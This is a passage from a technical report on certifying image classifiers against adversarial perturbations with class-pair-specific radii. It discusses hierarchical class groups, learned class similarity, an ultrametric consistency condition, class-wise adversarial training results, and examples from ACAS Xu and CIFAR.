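where ∇g(x) is the list of slopes at x and the star marks the norm that matches the one used for the perturbation. If the input first passes through a feature map, the formula also divides by the Lipschitz constant of that map. Take g(x) = x² − 1 as an example. At x = 3, the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the certified radius is 8/6, or about 1.33. The label really changes at x = 1, a distance of 2 away. A tangent plane puts no upper limit on the score, so the argument cannot certify the other class.

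Computing this radius took less than 3 milliseconds per input, while randomized smoothing took between 2 seconds and almost 2 minutes. In one experiment, the inputs were malware files drawn as images, with one pixel per byte. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and each byte can change by at most 1 on the scale used, so an L1 radius of r covers any rewriting of up to r bytes. Pfrommer and colleagues caution that this guarantee has little immediate practical value, because reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes. On CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, their network had a clean accuracy of 68.0%, while a method that certifies both directions reached 76.1%.

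Relaxing one direction can also allow a larger radius in the other. Suppose a benign and a malignant image are a distance of 1 apart, and the classifier has only these two labels. The certified regions around the two images cannot overlap, so their radii must sum to less than 1. A uniform radius must therefore be below 0.5, but if the radius for benign images drops to 0.1, the radius for malignant images can rise to almost 0.9.

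This assumes that the designer knows who controls the input and what they want. A spammer writes the spam but not other people's mail, so changes that make legitimate mail look like spam are no threat. Who might alter an image of a skin lesion, and why, is less clear. A missed cancer is worse for the patient than an unnecessary biopsy, but a clinic paid for each removal would profit from making benign lesions look malignant.

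### Groups taken from meaning

A designer can go through all 90 ordered pairs of ten classes, but a hundred classes have 9,900, so the designer may want to start from existing groups. CIFAR-100, for example, comes with 20 superclasses of five classes each, such as trees, fish and people.

Ma and colleagues use such groups to define a hierarchical adversarial example, which has to meet four conditions:

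1. The classifier labels the original image correctly.
2. People cannot tell the altered image from the original. In practice, this means that it lies within the permitted radius.
3. The classifier gives the altered image a wrong label.
4. The wrong label belongs to a different superclass from the true one.

The first three conditions describe any adversarial example. To rule out hierarchical adversarial examples, a certificate must guarantee the full radius between classes in different groups, but it doesn't have to guarantee any radius between classes in the same group.

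An ordinary untargeted attack is a poor test of robustness to mistakes outside the true class's group, because it stops at any wrong label, often a mild one, even if a serious one was also within reach. When Ma and colleagues ran a standard untargeted attack at 8/255 on three CIFAR-10 networks, 76% to 80% of the resulting mistakes confused one animal with another or one vehicle with another. On CIFAR-100, 37% to 39% of the mistakes stayed within the superclass, compared with about 4% for random wrong labels. They therefore target each label outside the true group in turn until an attempt succeeds or no labels are left.

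Ma and colleagues also assert that mistakes between groups have much more severe consequences than mistakes within them. Whether that is true depends on who made the groups and for what purpose. CIFAR-100 puts babies, boys, girls, men and women in one superclass, so mistaking a man for a woman counts as mild, although Ma and colleagues list gender and age among the features where mistakes raise ethical concerns. Dolphins and sharks look alike but are in different superclasses, so they keep the full radius whether or not confusing them does any harm. Ma and colleagues do allow for custom groups that reflect which mistakes are sensitive.

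Leino and Fredrikson's affinity sets are more flexible because they may overlap. Leino and Fredrikson suggest taking the sets from CIFAR-100 superclasses or from the tree of concepts behind ImageNet. A designer could cut that tree near the leaves, to group only breeds of dog, or nearer the root, for broader groups. Using the superclasses raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 28.1% to 32.3% at an L2 radius of 0.141. Part of this gain comes from an easier test, since an image now counts as correct if its true label is anywhere in a certified set that fits within one superclass.

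Affinity sets can also group classes that appear together. EuroSAT consists of small satellite images, each labeled with one of ten land uses, but a single image may show a highway that crosses a river or runs through a field. Leino and Fredrikson therefore gave every class a set containing itself, "highway" and "river". The model then doesn't have to separate forest from highway, or lake from highway, but it must still separate forest from lake. Groups that don't overlap could not express this. Certified accuracy rose from 74.9% to 79.8%, and to 81.9% when they also allowed annual and permanent crops to be grouped together.

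If an image shows both a road and a river, both labels are true and an attacker gains little by choosing between them. But Leino and Fredrikson also justify the sets with two images that only look alike, one of a river and one of a highway, where one of the labels is false. This may not matter for land-use statistics, but it would to someone planning an evacuation route.

### Turn advisories for aircraft

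Classes that represent actions often have a natural order, and neighbouring actions may be close enough to exchange. The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), the system chooses one of five advisories: strong left, weak left, clear of conflict, weak right or strong right. A strong turn is twice as fast as a weak one. The choice depends on the intruding aircraft's distance, direction, heading and speed, the unmanned aircraft's own speed, the time until the two lose vertical separation, and the system's previous advisory.

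The US Federal Aviation Administration explored a version with 45 neural networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of separation. In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) examined one of these networks. They sorted 2.66 million inputs with known advisories into clusters, each with a single correct advisory, and drew a ball around the centre of each cluster. For each wrong advisory, they then used an exhaustive solver to search the ball for a point where the network ranks that advisory above the correct one. If no such point exists, the ball is a targeted safe region for that advisory. They illustrate the purpose with a traffic light, where a car must never mistake green for red or red for green, but mistaking green for yellow may be tolerable.

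The solver had 12 hours for each of the 40 densest clusters. It ruled out all wrong advisories in 18 of them, and in 9 others it ruled out some but ran out of time on the rest. It found counterexamples in 6. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) later reported 125 regions that were safe against every wrong advisory and 52 that were safe against specific ones. Those 52 regions would not have qualified for an ordinary certificate.

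These results record what the solver could prove. Leino and Fredrikson turned the idea into a rule chosen in advance, which lets the advisory change by at most one step to the left or right. Their affinity sets are the four pairs of neighbours, such as "strong left" with "weak left". Each certified set must fit within one pair, so an attacker can never choose among three advisories. A radius table that relaxed "weak left" towards both of its neighbours would let an attacker choose among all three.

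The real data are not public, so Leino and Fredrikson generated random inputs and labelled them with a published ACAS Xu network. The closest inputs with different labels were about 0.02 apart in the L2 norm, and they set the radius to half of that, 0.01. The new network was certified and correct, meaning that it agreed with the published network, on 74.9% of inputs, and it abstained on 19.5%. It certified a whole batch in milliseconds, whereas the solver had averaged 7.6 hours per point and timed out on 16% of points. The two methods used different networks and radii, so only the difference in speed is clear. Leino and Fredrikson also give no result for an ordinary certificate on the same data, so the benefit of exchanging neighbours is unknown.

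Neighbouring advisories are probably not always safe to exchange either. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) lists properties that ACAS Xu networks should have. If the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network may output either "weak left" or "clear of conflict". But if a slower aircraft is directly ahead, it must never output "clear of conflict", even though that is only one step from a weak turn. Conversely, some counterexamples in *DeepSafe* confused the two most distant advisories, with "strong left" in place of "strong right". Experts on the system confirmed these errors but considered them border cases of little importance, perhaps because either turn would have avoided the intruder. So the harm depends on the situation as well as on the two labels. Because ACAS Xu uses 45 separate networks, a designer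 could give each network its own radius table and relax "clear of conflict" only where the vertical separation is large.

### Deciding pair by pair

A safe default is to keep the full radius for every pair until someone has written down a reason to relax it. Existing class groupings can shorten the review. CIFAR-100 has only 400 ordered pairs within its superclasses, so a designer can examine these first and then add any harmless pairs whose classes belong to different superclasses.

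For each ordered pair, the designer writes down what the system or its user will do after the wrong label, in the worst situation where the mistake could plausibly happen. If the answer varies a lot between situations, it may help to split the class or to use separate tables. The designer then asks who could alter such an input and whether they would profit. Only if the mistake is tolerable on both counts does the difficulty of the pair matter. Relaxing an easy pair gains little, so its radius can stay. For a hard pair, the tests for overlap, label changes and loose bounds show whether a smaller radius is needed. The opposite direction gets its own decision. Some entries might look like this:

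| True class and wrong label | Consequence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesion labelled benign | Treatment comes too late | Keep the full radius and refer uncertified images to a doctor |
| Benign lesion labelled malignant | Unnecessary biopsy | Relax, unless someone who handles the images profits from it |
| Limit of 40 read as 30 | The car slows down a little | Relax |
| Limit of 30 read as 80 | The car drives dangerously fast | Keep the full radius |
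| River labelled highway, for land-use statistics | Slightly wrong totals | Relax |
| "Weak left" replaced by "clear of conflict" | Possible collision if the intruder is near | Relax only where vertical separation is large |

The record should also name the intended use and the person who judged the harm. If someone later uses the satellite classifier to plan evacuation routes, the entry for rivers and highways is no longer valid, and the network needs a new certificate for that pair at the full radius.

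## Learning class similarity from a model or from data

Many datasets have no superclasses, and ready-made groups are based on what the classes mean rather than on which ones a network confuses. Wang and colleagues therefore derive their groups from a trained network. This takes little work and gives a sensible result on CIFAR-10, but on pictures of clothes it separates classes that belong together.

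### From weight vectors to a tree

The last layer of a classifier computes the score of class i as

sᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ,

where h is the list of features from the earlier layers, wᵢ is a weight vector that sets how much each feature counts for or against the class, and bᵢ is a constant. If two classes have similar weight vectors, the same features raise both scores, as fur might for cats and dogs.

Wang and colleagues train a network with no robustness requirement and take each class's weight vector from the last layer. They then use agglomerative clustering to build a tree of classes. Each class starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two nearest clusters and updates the distances until one cluster is left. The distance between two single classes can be the L2 distance between their weight vectors. Wang and colleagues do not specify how to measure distances involving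 larger clusters. A common choice is to average the distances between the classes in one cluster and those in the other.

Here is an example with invented distances:

| | Dog | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Dog | – | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Car | – | – | 1.5 |

Cat and dog are nearest, so they merge first. Their cluster is (3.0 + 3.2)/2 = 3.1 from the car and 3.5 from the truck. The car and the truck are only 1.5 apart, so they merge next. The two remaining clusters are 3.3 apart on average and merge last. Undoing this last merge separates animals from vehicles, which is the top-level split. Cutting the tree lower leaves more groups and so relaxes fewer pairs. For example, a cut at a distance between 1.0 and 1.5 leaves three groups, with the car and the truck each alone.

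### The published groups and the misplaced shirt

On CIFAR-10, the top-level split separates the four vehicle classes from the six animal classes. The next split among the vehicles separates airplanes and ships from cars and trucks.

The second dataset, Fashion-MNIST, has 70,000 small grayscale images from the catalogue of the online shop Zalando, in ten classes. Wang and colleagues give a top-level split with T-shirt, pullover and coat in one group and trouser, dress, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boot in the other. Their first experiments required the full radius between classes in different groups and none between classes in the same group. A shirt therefore needed the full radius against a T-shirt but none against an ankle boot.

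Published confusion matrices, which count how often a model labels each class as each other class, suggest a different grouping. In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019), the network mistakes shirts for T-shirts, coats, pullovers and dresses, and the similarity among the four kinds of top limits its overall accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026) describe a network that first sorts clothes into broad categories, such as tops and bottoms, to reduce confusion among shirts, T-shirts and coats. Very different classifiers also have difficulty with the tops, which are the hardest classes to separate in *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference* (2026) and account for the main confusions in *Image classification via a quantum-inspired strategy involving a mixture of experts* (2026).

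The printed split could be a misprint, but the errors that Wang and colleagues report suggest that they really used it. The table shows how many mistakes crossed the border between the groups when they trained the network for a uniform radius:

| Dataset and radius | Clean error | Between-group error | Share of mistakes crossing the border | Share if wrong labels were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
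| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.25% | 8.62% | 19% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.10% | 13.77% | 24% | 53% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 15.40% | 9.23% | 60% | 47% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | 26.22% | 13.66% | 52% | 47% |

Few mistakes cross the border on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, more mistakes cross it than would by chance, as expected if the border separates shirts from the other tops.

Relaxing the robustness requirement for pairs within these groups does little to reduce mistakes between them. In one model for Fashion-MNIST, a network certified at radius 0.3 chooses the group, and ordinary networks then choose the label. Mistakes within the groups fell from 12.56% of the test pictures with the uniform network to 2.94%, but mistakes between the groups stayed almost the same, at 13.65%. Wang and colleagues attribute their larger gains on CIFAR-10 to its greater complexity, but the misplaced border between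 the Fashion-MNIST groups explains the difference at least as well.

The way the weights are trained may be part of the problem. For each training picture, a standard training step changes the weight vector of class j in proportion to (yⱼ − pⱼ)h, where pⱼ is the probability the network gives to class j, and yⱼ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Suppose the network gives a picture of a T-shirt a probability of 0.6 for "T-shirt" and 0.4 for "shirt". The step then changes the T-shirt vector in proportion to 0.4h and the shirt vector in proportion to −0.4h, while the trouser vector does not change. Confusion between two classes can therefore push their weight vectors apart even though their pictures look alike. The CIFAR-10 result shows that this effect does not always dominate.

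A tree also has to put every class in a group. Suppose that the T-shirt and pullover are 1.0 apart, that the shirt is 1.2 from the dress, 1.3 from the T-shirt and 1.5 from the pullover, and that the dress is much farther from the T-shirt and pullover. The T-shirt and pullover merge first. The shirt is then 1.4 from their cluster on average, so it joins the dress. The shirt and T-shirt end up on opposite sides of the border because the shirt is 0.1 closer to the dress than to the T-shirt.

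The labels are also doubtful. *Tensor-based algorithms for image classification* (2019) attributes the difficulty of classifying shirts to ambiguous category definitions. *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets* (2019) lists questionable training labels, including those of at least ten pictures that could show either a shirt or a T-shirt. If the labels do not follow a clear rule, better training will not produce a large radius between the two classes.

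### Other measures of similarity

A designer can replace the weight distances with several other measures:

| Measure | What it captures | Work needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer weights | Which features count for each class | One trained network, no further pictures | May separate classes that the network confuses |
| Confusion matrix | Mistakes on unperturbed pictures | One run over labelled pictures | Too few mistakes in an accurate network |
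| Average class probabilities | How much probability each wrong label gets | The same run | Depends on how confident the network is |
| Distance between feature means | How far apart the centres of two classes lie | The same run | Ignores how widely each class spreads |
| Success of targeted attacks | How often an attacker can produce a given label | One attack per picture and wrong label | A weak attack misses some pairs |
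| Per-pair verified error | How often a proof fails to exclude a label | One verification per picture | Mixes closeness with loose bounds |

Estimating class similarity from a confusion matrix takes many test pictures, because only the mistakes are informative. A network with an error of 5% makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 test pictures, an average of fewer than six for each of the 90 ordered pairs in CIFAR-10. Averaging the network's predicted probabilities avoids this problem because it uses every picture, including those classified correctly.

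Targeted attacks measure something closer to what a certificate must exclude, but they take much more computation. With 20 steps per attack, 10,000 pictures and nine wrong labels per picture, they need 1.8 million gradient computations. A hundred classes would need almost 20 million. Per-pair verified error comes closest to the planned guarantee and takes little computation with interval bounds. However, it needs a network already trained for certification, and proofs can fail for pairs whose pictures are far apart, as happened with the MNIST digits.

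In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured the distances between the mean features of each class in an adversarially trained network. Classes with a smaller average distance to the others tended to have lower accuracy under attack. The spread of features within a class showed no such relation. In another experiment, they trained one network on cats and four other animals, and a second on cats and four vehicles. Cats had the lowest accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second. The difficulty of a class therefore depends on which other classes are present, which supports setting a separate radius for each class pair.

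Lee and colleagues use similarity to decide how strongly to train each class, and the choice of measure hardly mattered. Accuracy under attack for the worst CIFAR-10 class rose from 21.31% to 30.53% with average probabilities and to 29.60% with feature similarity, a gap no larger than the roughly one-point difference between repeated runs. But their method turns similarity into gradual weights, so a small error in the measure has a small effect. If classes are instead grouped by cutting a tree, the same error can move a pair from no required radius to the full one.

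### Ordinary or robust networks

Wang and colleagues measured similarity on an ordinary network, although the certificate concerns a robust one. Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of network in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*. They removed the activation functions and normalisation layers from trained networks and replaced max pooling with average pooling. The resulting networks are linear, so each class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Each class therefore has a vector with one weight per pixel value, and the cosine between two classes' vectors measures how similar the vectors are, from −1 to 1.

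In a robust CIFAR-10 network, the cosines were close to 1 between two animal classes or two vehicle classes, and close to −1 between an animal class and a vehicle class. This pattern was less clear in ordinary networks. The feature means within each group were also closer together in the robust network.

Attacks on the robust network followed the same division. Bai and colleagues report success rates of almost zero between animals and vehicles at a radius of 8/255. The attack was untargeted, so this figure understates what a determined attacker could do. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) reports a less clear division. In its attack on 1,000 cat pictures, a robust network labelled 254 as dogs, 387 as other animals and 97 as vehicles.

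Tian and colleagues also tested whether the vulnerability comes from the specific pair of classes. They removed the dogs from the training set and retrained the model. Of 200 cat pictures that an attack had made the original model label as dogs, 119 then resisted the attack. The attack could still change the label of the other 81 to some other class. Relaxing only the radius between cats and dogs would probably leave many such pictures without a full certificate.

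These results favour measuring similarity on a network adversarially trained at the planned radius. Adversarial training uses no bounds, so loose bounds cannot distort the result. But with ten attack steps per image, it needs about eleven times as many gradient computations as ordinary training. An ordinarily trained network is enough for a first list of candidates.

### Direction and stability

Clustering needs one distance per pair of classes, but a network may mistake cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats. Averaging the two rates gives a single number but hides which mistake is more common, and this matters when only one of them is harmful. On all six datasets that Tian and colleagues studied, the confusion matrices under attack were roughly symmetric.

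Any remaining asymmetry depends partly on where training puts the boundary. When Tian and colleagues weakened the robustness penalty for dogs, accuracy under attack rose from 26.2% to 33.6% for cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% for dogs. A high error in one direction is therefore not enough reason to relax the robustness requirement in that direction, because moving the boundary may reduce that error while increasing the error in the other direction.

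Some patterns persist across models. Tian and colleagues found that cars were the most robust CIFAR-10 class and cats the most vulnerable in every combination of attack and training method they tried. A clustering tree may still be unstable, because a small change in the distances can move a class near a border into a different group. Wang and colleagues give one tree per dataset and do not report how often another training run would produce the same groups.

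Some classes belong to no group. Trousers are easy to recognise in *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference*, and both trousers and bags have low error rates in *Tensor-based algorithms for image classification*. The top-level split still groups them with shirts and shoes and relaxes the radius for all those pairs. Such classes can stay ungrouped and keep the full radius against every other class.

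### When the model's weakness becomes the reason to relax

Learned groups can be circular. If poor training makes a network confuse two classes, the designer may conclude that they are similar, require a smaller radius for that pair, and report higher certified accuracy as a result.

Tian and colleagues produced a false similarity of this kind by adding coloured backgrounds to MNIST digits. Attacks could then easily make the network confuse digits that shared a background, whatever their shapes, although ordinary accuracy hardly changed. Grouping classes by attack results would have relaxed the robustness requirement for pairs because of their background. In photographs, too, much of the apparent similarity between cats and dogs came from the surroundings. Replacing the backgrounds of the 1,000 cat pictures with white reduced the number that the network labelled as dogs under attack from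 254 to 136.

Recent work on robust training aims to use the same measurements to strengthen the weakest classes, as DAFA does, rather than to reduce the radius. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) derives class similarity from the confusion matrix. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) uses the confusion matrix under attack, in which the largest column sum of mistakes is the error of the worst class. High confusion can justify either more training effort or a smaller radius, and the designer should try more training first.

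### Checks before accepting a grouping

1. Calculate the share of mistakes that cross each border and compare it with the share for random wrong labels. Then list the most frequent wrong labels for every class. A label on the far side of a border, like "T-shirt" for shirts, needs a closer look.
2. Go through the relaxed pairs and restore the full radius wherever confusion is rare. The published Fashion-MNIST split relaxes 24 of the 45 pairs. One group for the four tops and another for the three kinds of shoe, with the other classes alone, would relax only nine.
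3. Repeat the clustering with several training runs, another linkage rule and a second measure of similarity. If a pair shares a group in only three of five runs, decide about it individually.
4. Change backgrounds, colours and other irrelevant features, and measure again. If the confusion disappears, improve the training data before relaxing the pair.
5. Choose the groups on pictures that play no part in the final test, and fix them before calculating verified error. Otherwise, the groups may fit the accidental failures of one network on one test set.
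6. Review the remaining pairs for harm, in both directions.

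## Setting the radius for each class pair

After deciding which class pairs to relax, the designer must set a radius for each. Wang and colleagues leave this choice to the user and advise only that the radius can grow as the classes become less similar. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, they required a radius of 8/255 between animals and vehicles, 2/255 at later splits of groups with more than two classes, and no robustness between the last two classes of a group, such as car and truck. They give no reason for these numbers, which are the customary ones. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 to match earlier work.

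### Two starting points

A designer can base the radius on the attacker's budget, which is the largest change the attacker could plausibly make. If a person looks over the pictures, for instance, the budget is the largest change that this person would overlook. A radius equal to the budget has a clear meaning because it covers every attack the designer expects. But the budget is the same for all class pairs. Someone who can shift every colour value of a cat picture by 8 steps can do so whether they want the label "dog" or "truck". Setting a smaller radius for one pair therefore leaves some possible attacks uncovered, which is justified only if confusing those two classes does little harm.

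The radii can also be set from the data, where the radius for two classes can be at most half the smallest distance between them. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) develops a similar idea in theory, for two classes. It defines an ideal classifier that extends the best possible labels from the data to the surrounding points, and gives each input a region that reaches as far as this classifier's boundary. The ideal classifier is robust on these regions without losing any accuracy.

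This ceiling keeps the designer from choosing an impossible radius, but it is not based on any information about attackers. It also depends only on the two closest images. Half the smallest distance between MNIST training digits with different labels is 0.369, but *Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) reached an average certified radius of 0.38 on the test digits, because most digits are farther from other classes than the closest two are. For photographs, the ceiling rarely matters at the usual settings, and *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) assumes this in its theory.

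To combine the two, the designer starts every entry at the attacker's budget and lowers it below the ceiling wherever the ceiling is smaller than the budget. The designer then reduces an entry further only if the mistake is tolerable, and only as far as this improves accuracy. To find that point, the designer trains several models, for example with radii of 8/255, 4/255, 2/255 and zero for that pair, and compares their clean error on images not used in the final test.

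### What a table demands of the data

With a uniform radius, two inputs of different classes conflict if their balls overlap. A radius table changes this rule slightly. The derivation below is original to this report.

Suppose the table is symmetric, so that εᵢⱼ = εⱼᵢ, and any two inputs from different classes i and j are more than 2εᵢⱼ apart. Then the rule that works for a uniform radius, which gives each point the label of the nearest input, also satisfies the whole table. Let p be any point, let x be the nearest input, of class i, and let z be an input of another class j. Since p is at least as close to x as to z, the triangle inequality implies that the distance from x to z is at most twice the distance from p to z. The distance from x to z is more than 2εᵢⱼ, so p is more than εᵢⱼ away from z, and the requirement at z permits the label i at p.

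A designer can therefore set each entry just below half the smallest distance for that pair, and the requirements will not conflict on the available images. As with a uniform radius, training may still fail to find a classifier that meets them.

If the table is not symmetric, the balls of two inputs overlap when the distance between them is at most εᵢⱼ + εⱼᵢ, and checking pairs is no longer enough. For example, suppose three inputs of classes A, B and C lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. The required radius is 0.6 from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, and zero in the opposite directions. The two radii for each pair add up to 0.6, which is less than the distance of 1, so no two inputs conflict. But the centre of the triangle is 0.58 from every corner, so the requirement at A excludes the label B there, the one at B excludes C, and the one at C excludes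 A. If these are the only classes, no label remains. A simple way to avoid this problem is to run the check with the larger of the two entries in both directions.

### The third-label loophole

If the table is symmetric and two inputs, one from class i and one from class j, are less than 2εᵢⱼ apart, both can pass only if their midpoint has neither label. This is impossible with two classes, so at least one input must fail, but with three classes the midpoint may get the third label.

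Let the radius between A and B be 1, and the radius between C and each of them be 0.2. Place an input of class A at 0 and one of class B at 1.5. The classifier cannot return B within 1 of the first input or A within 1 of the second, so it can return neither between 0.5 and 1. It can return C there, because every point in that interval is more than 0.2 from both inputs. A classifier that returns A below 0.5, C from 0.5 to 1 and B above 1 therefore satisfies the table, even though the distance between the inputs is less than 2, twice the radius between A and B.

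The two inputs can be even closer, as long as the distance between them exceeds the radius between A and B plus the larger of the two radii to C. In this example, the distance must exceed 1 + 0.2 = 1.2.

The loophole closes if, among any three classes, the two largest radii are equal. In symbols, every three classes i, j and k must satisfy

εᵢⱼ ≤ max(εᵢₖ, εⱼₖ).

Mathematicians call this the ultrametric condition. The proof again uses the midpoint. Suppose that x has class i, z has class j, and they are at most 2εᵢⱼ apart. Their midpoint is within εᵢⱼ of both, so it cannot have label i or j. For any third label k, at least one of εᵢₖ and εⱼₖ is as large as εᵢⱼ, so the requirement at x or at z excludes k too, and no label is left for the midpoint. When a table meets the condition, the radius for each pair therefore cannot exceed half the smallest distance between the two classes. In other tables,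 a pair's radius can sometimes be larger than this.

The harm from this loophole depends on the third label. Suppose a designer keeps the full radius between cats and dogs but uses a smaller radius from each to trucks. A network could meet the strict requirement by placing a strip of inputs labelled "truck" between the cats and the dogs. The verified error would be low, but an attacker could make the network classify either animal as a truck.

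The same arrangement is sensible for classes with a natural order, such as aircraft advisories. If "weak left" has a small radius to both "strong left" and "clear of conflict", while those two keep a large radius from each other, the table breaks the condition. The strip between "strong left" and "clear of conflict" then gets the label "weak left", which is a reasonable compromise. If abstaining is safe, an output that means "no answer", like the one Leino and colleagues add to their networks, can also fill such a strip.

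If the third label would be harmful, the designer can raise one of the two smaller radii until it equals the largest. In the example, raising the radius between A and C from 0.2 to 1 is enough, although A and C must then be farther apart. Lowering the radius between A and B to 0.2 would also work but would remove most of that pair's protection.

### Radii from a class tree

A class tree is an easy way to meet the condition. Each branching point is assigned a radius, and the radius for two classes is the one at the point where they separate. Among any three classes, either all separate at the same point or one separates first from the other two. In the second case, the first class has the same radius to both of the others, which separate further down the tree. If the radii never increase towards the leaves, the two largest of the three radii are equal in both cases.

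Wang and colleagues impose the same rule on their tree of networks, where each node must be at least as robust as the nodes below it. Their levels of 8/255, 2/255 and zero satisfy this rule, so a network that met all three levels could not use the loophole.

A tree cannot express every useful table, though. It gives a class the same radius towards every member of a distant group, and it gives each pair of classes the same radius in both directions. The designer may therefore take initial values from a tree, change individual entries after the review of harm, and then recheck every group of three classes. Ten classes have 120 such groups and a hundred classes have 161,700, which a computer can check almost instantly.

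### Experiments with unequal training radii

Most experiments with unequal radii use adversarial training and set a radius for each class or each example. They began with the observation that adversarial training hurts some classes much more than others. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that it raised clean error on CIFAR-10 from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats, but only from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars.

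The method starts from a robust network and tests each class on separate validation images. If attacks succeed too often on correctly classified images of a class, it trains that class with a larger radius, up to 16/255. Enlarging the radius alone reduced the worst class's error under attack from 82.7% to 75.5%. Changing only the class weights in training reduced it to 73.3%, and making both changes reduced it to 69.5%. Enlarging the radius also raised the average error on clean images from 15.5% to 16.9%.

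Lee and colleagues shrink the radius for easy classes and enlarge it for similar, harder ones. The size of the shift depends on the probability the network gives the easier class on pictures of the harder one, multiplied by the probability it gives the easier class on that class's own pictures. Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.2 on cat pictures and 0.6 on dog pictures. The method then shifts 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 of the normal radius from dogs to cats. If no other class is involved, cats train at 1.12 times the normal radius (about 9/255) and dogs at 0.88 times (about 7/255).

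*CFA* (2023) does the opposite and trains hard classes at a smaller radius. Lee and colleagues compared the complete methods on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Radius for hard classes | Average accuracy under attack | Accuracy of the worst class under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform radius | Unchanged | 49.80% | 21.31% |
| Xu and colleagues | Larger | 44.68% | 25.84% |
| *CFA* | Smaller | 50.78% | 27.62% |
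| Lee and colleagues | Larger, at the expense of similar classes | 49.05% | 30.53% |

All three methods also change other parts of training, so the table does not isolate the effect of the radius. When Lee and colleagues changed only the radius, the worst class rose to 23.64%, about a quarter of the gain from their full method. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) argues that a larger radius is unnecessary and instead strengthens the attack during training by perturbing the network's weights. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* objects that most class-wise methods set their weights by rules of thumb, without theoretical guarantees. It is not even settled whether a hard class should train at a larger or a smaller radius.

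Other methods give each example its own radius. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) multiplies the usual radius of 8/255 by exp(αm), where m is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class. With the paper's CIFAR-10 setting of α = 0.58, a confidently classified picture with m = 0.8 gets a radius of 12.7/255, and a misclassified one with m = −0.5 gets 6/255. In a large network, accuracy under attack rose from 51.92% to 54.16% and clean accuracy from 86.21% to 86.82%. The method also used a radius of only 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 training rounds, so the schedule may account for part of the gain.

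The same comparison shows that testing by attack can be misleading. MMA, an earlier method that trains each example at the smallest perturbation that fools the network, scored 57.12% under a 20-step attack, slightly above the 56.12% of ordinary adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, MMA scored 44.52%, well below the 51.92% of ordinary adversarial training.

Nurlanov and colleagues provide the main evidence based on proofs. For each training image, their method searches for the largest radius, up to a limit, at which interval bounds certify the correct label. It then trains the network at that radius, which tends to increase the radius. A misclassified image has a radius of zero, so the network first learns to label it correctly. The search makes each training step take about 3.3 times as long.

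On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8.8/255, individual radii raised clean accuracy from 48.94% to 62.21% while the average certified radius stayed near 3.7/255. Most of this gain does not require individual radii, since the uniform method reached 62.84% at almost the same average radius once training also gave weight to unperturbed images. With the same adjustment, individual radii reached 64.63%. The advantage of individual radii was greater for more accurate networks. At 75% clean accuracy, the average certified radius was about 1.6/255 with individual radii and 0.8/255 without them.

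Individual settings can also give the attacker a new target. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses a second network to choose the noise strength for each input. This improved the certified results if the attacker did not attack the second network.

These experiments offer only indirect guidance for a radius table. Most test robustness with attacks, which cannot certify it, and according to *GF-Score* (2026), class-wise training methods provide no way to audit a finished model. The experiments also set radii per class or per example. A class-wise radius gives every entry in a row of the table the same value, so it cannot be small from cat to dog and large from cat to truck. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) comes closest to treating pairs, because it also evens out which wrong labels the attacks produce, but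 its worst class fell to 17.82% in the comparison by Lee and colleagues.

The class-wise methods also have a different goal, which is to make the classes more equally robust. They vary the radius in training but test every class at the same radius. A radius table instead allows some class pairs more protection than others. As with the class-wise methods, the best radius for training may differ from the radius that the designer wants to certify, so the two need separate tuning.

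### A worked example

Suppose a camera at a toll gate distinguishes cats, dogs, cars and trucks. It is used to warn drivers about animals on the road and to charge trucks more than cars. The designer expects attackers to change each colour value by at most 8/255, so the radius for every class pair starts at 8/255. If the pictures are spaced like those in CIFAR-10, the ceiling on the radius is at least 27/255 for every pair, so the data do not require lowering any radius.

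Mistaking an animal for a vehicle suppresses a warning, and mistaking a vehicle for an animal lets the vehicle pass without paying, so the radius for these pairs stays at 8/255. Cats and dogs trigger the same warning, so the designer can reduce the radius for this pair. Suppose trial runs give a clean error of 24% with a cat-dog radius of 8/255, 20% with 4/255, 17% with 2/255 and 16% with zero. Going from 2/255 to zero lowers the error by only one point and removes all remaining protection for this pair, so 2/255 is a reasonable choice.

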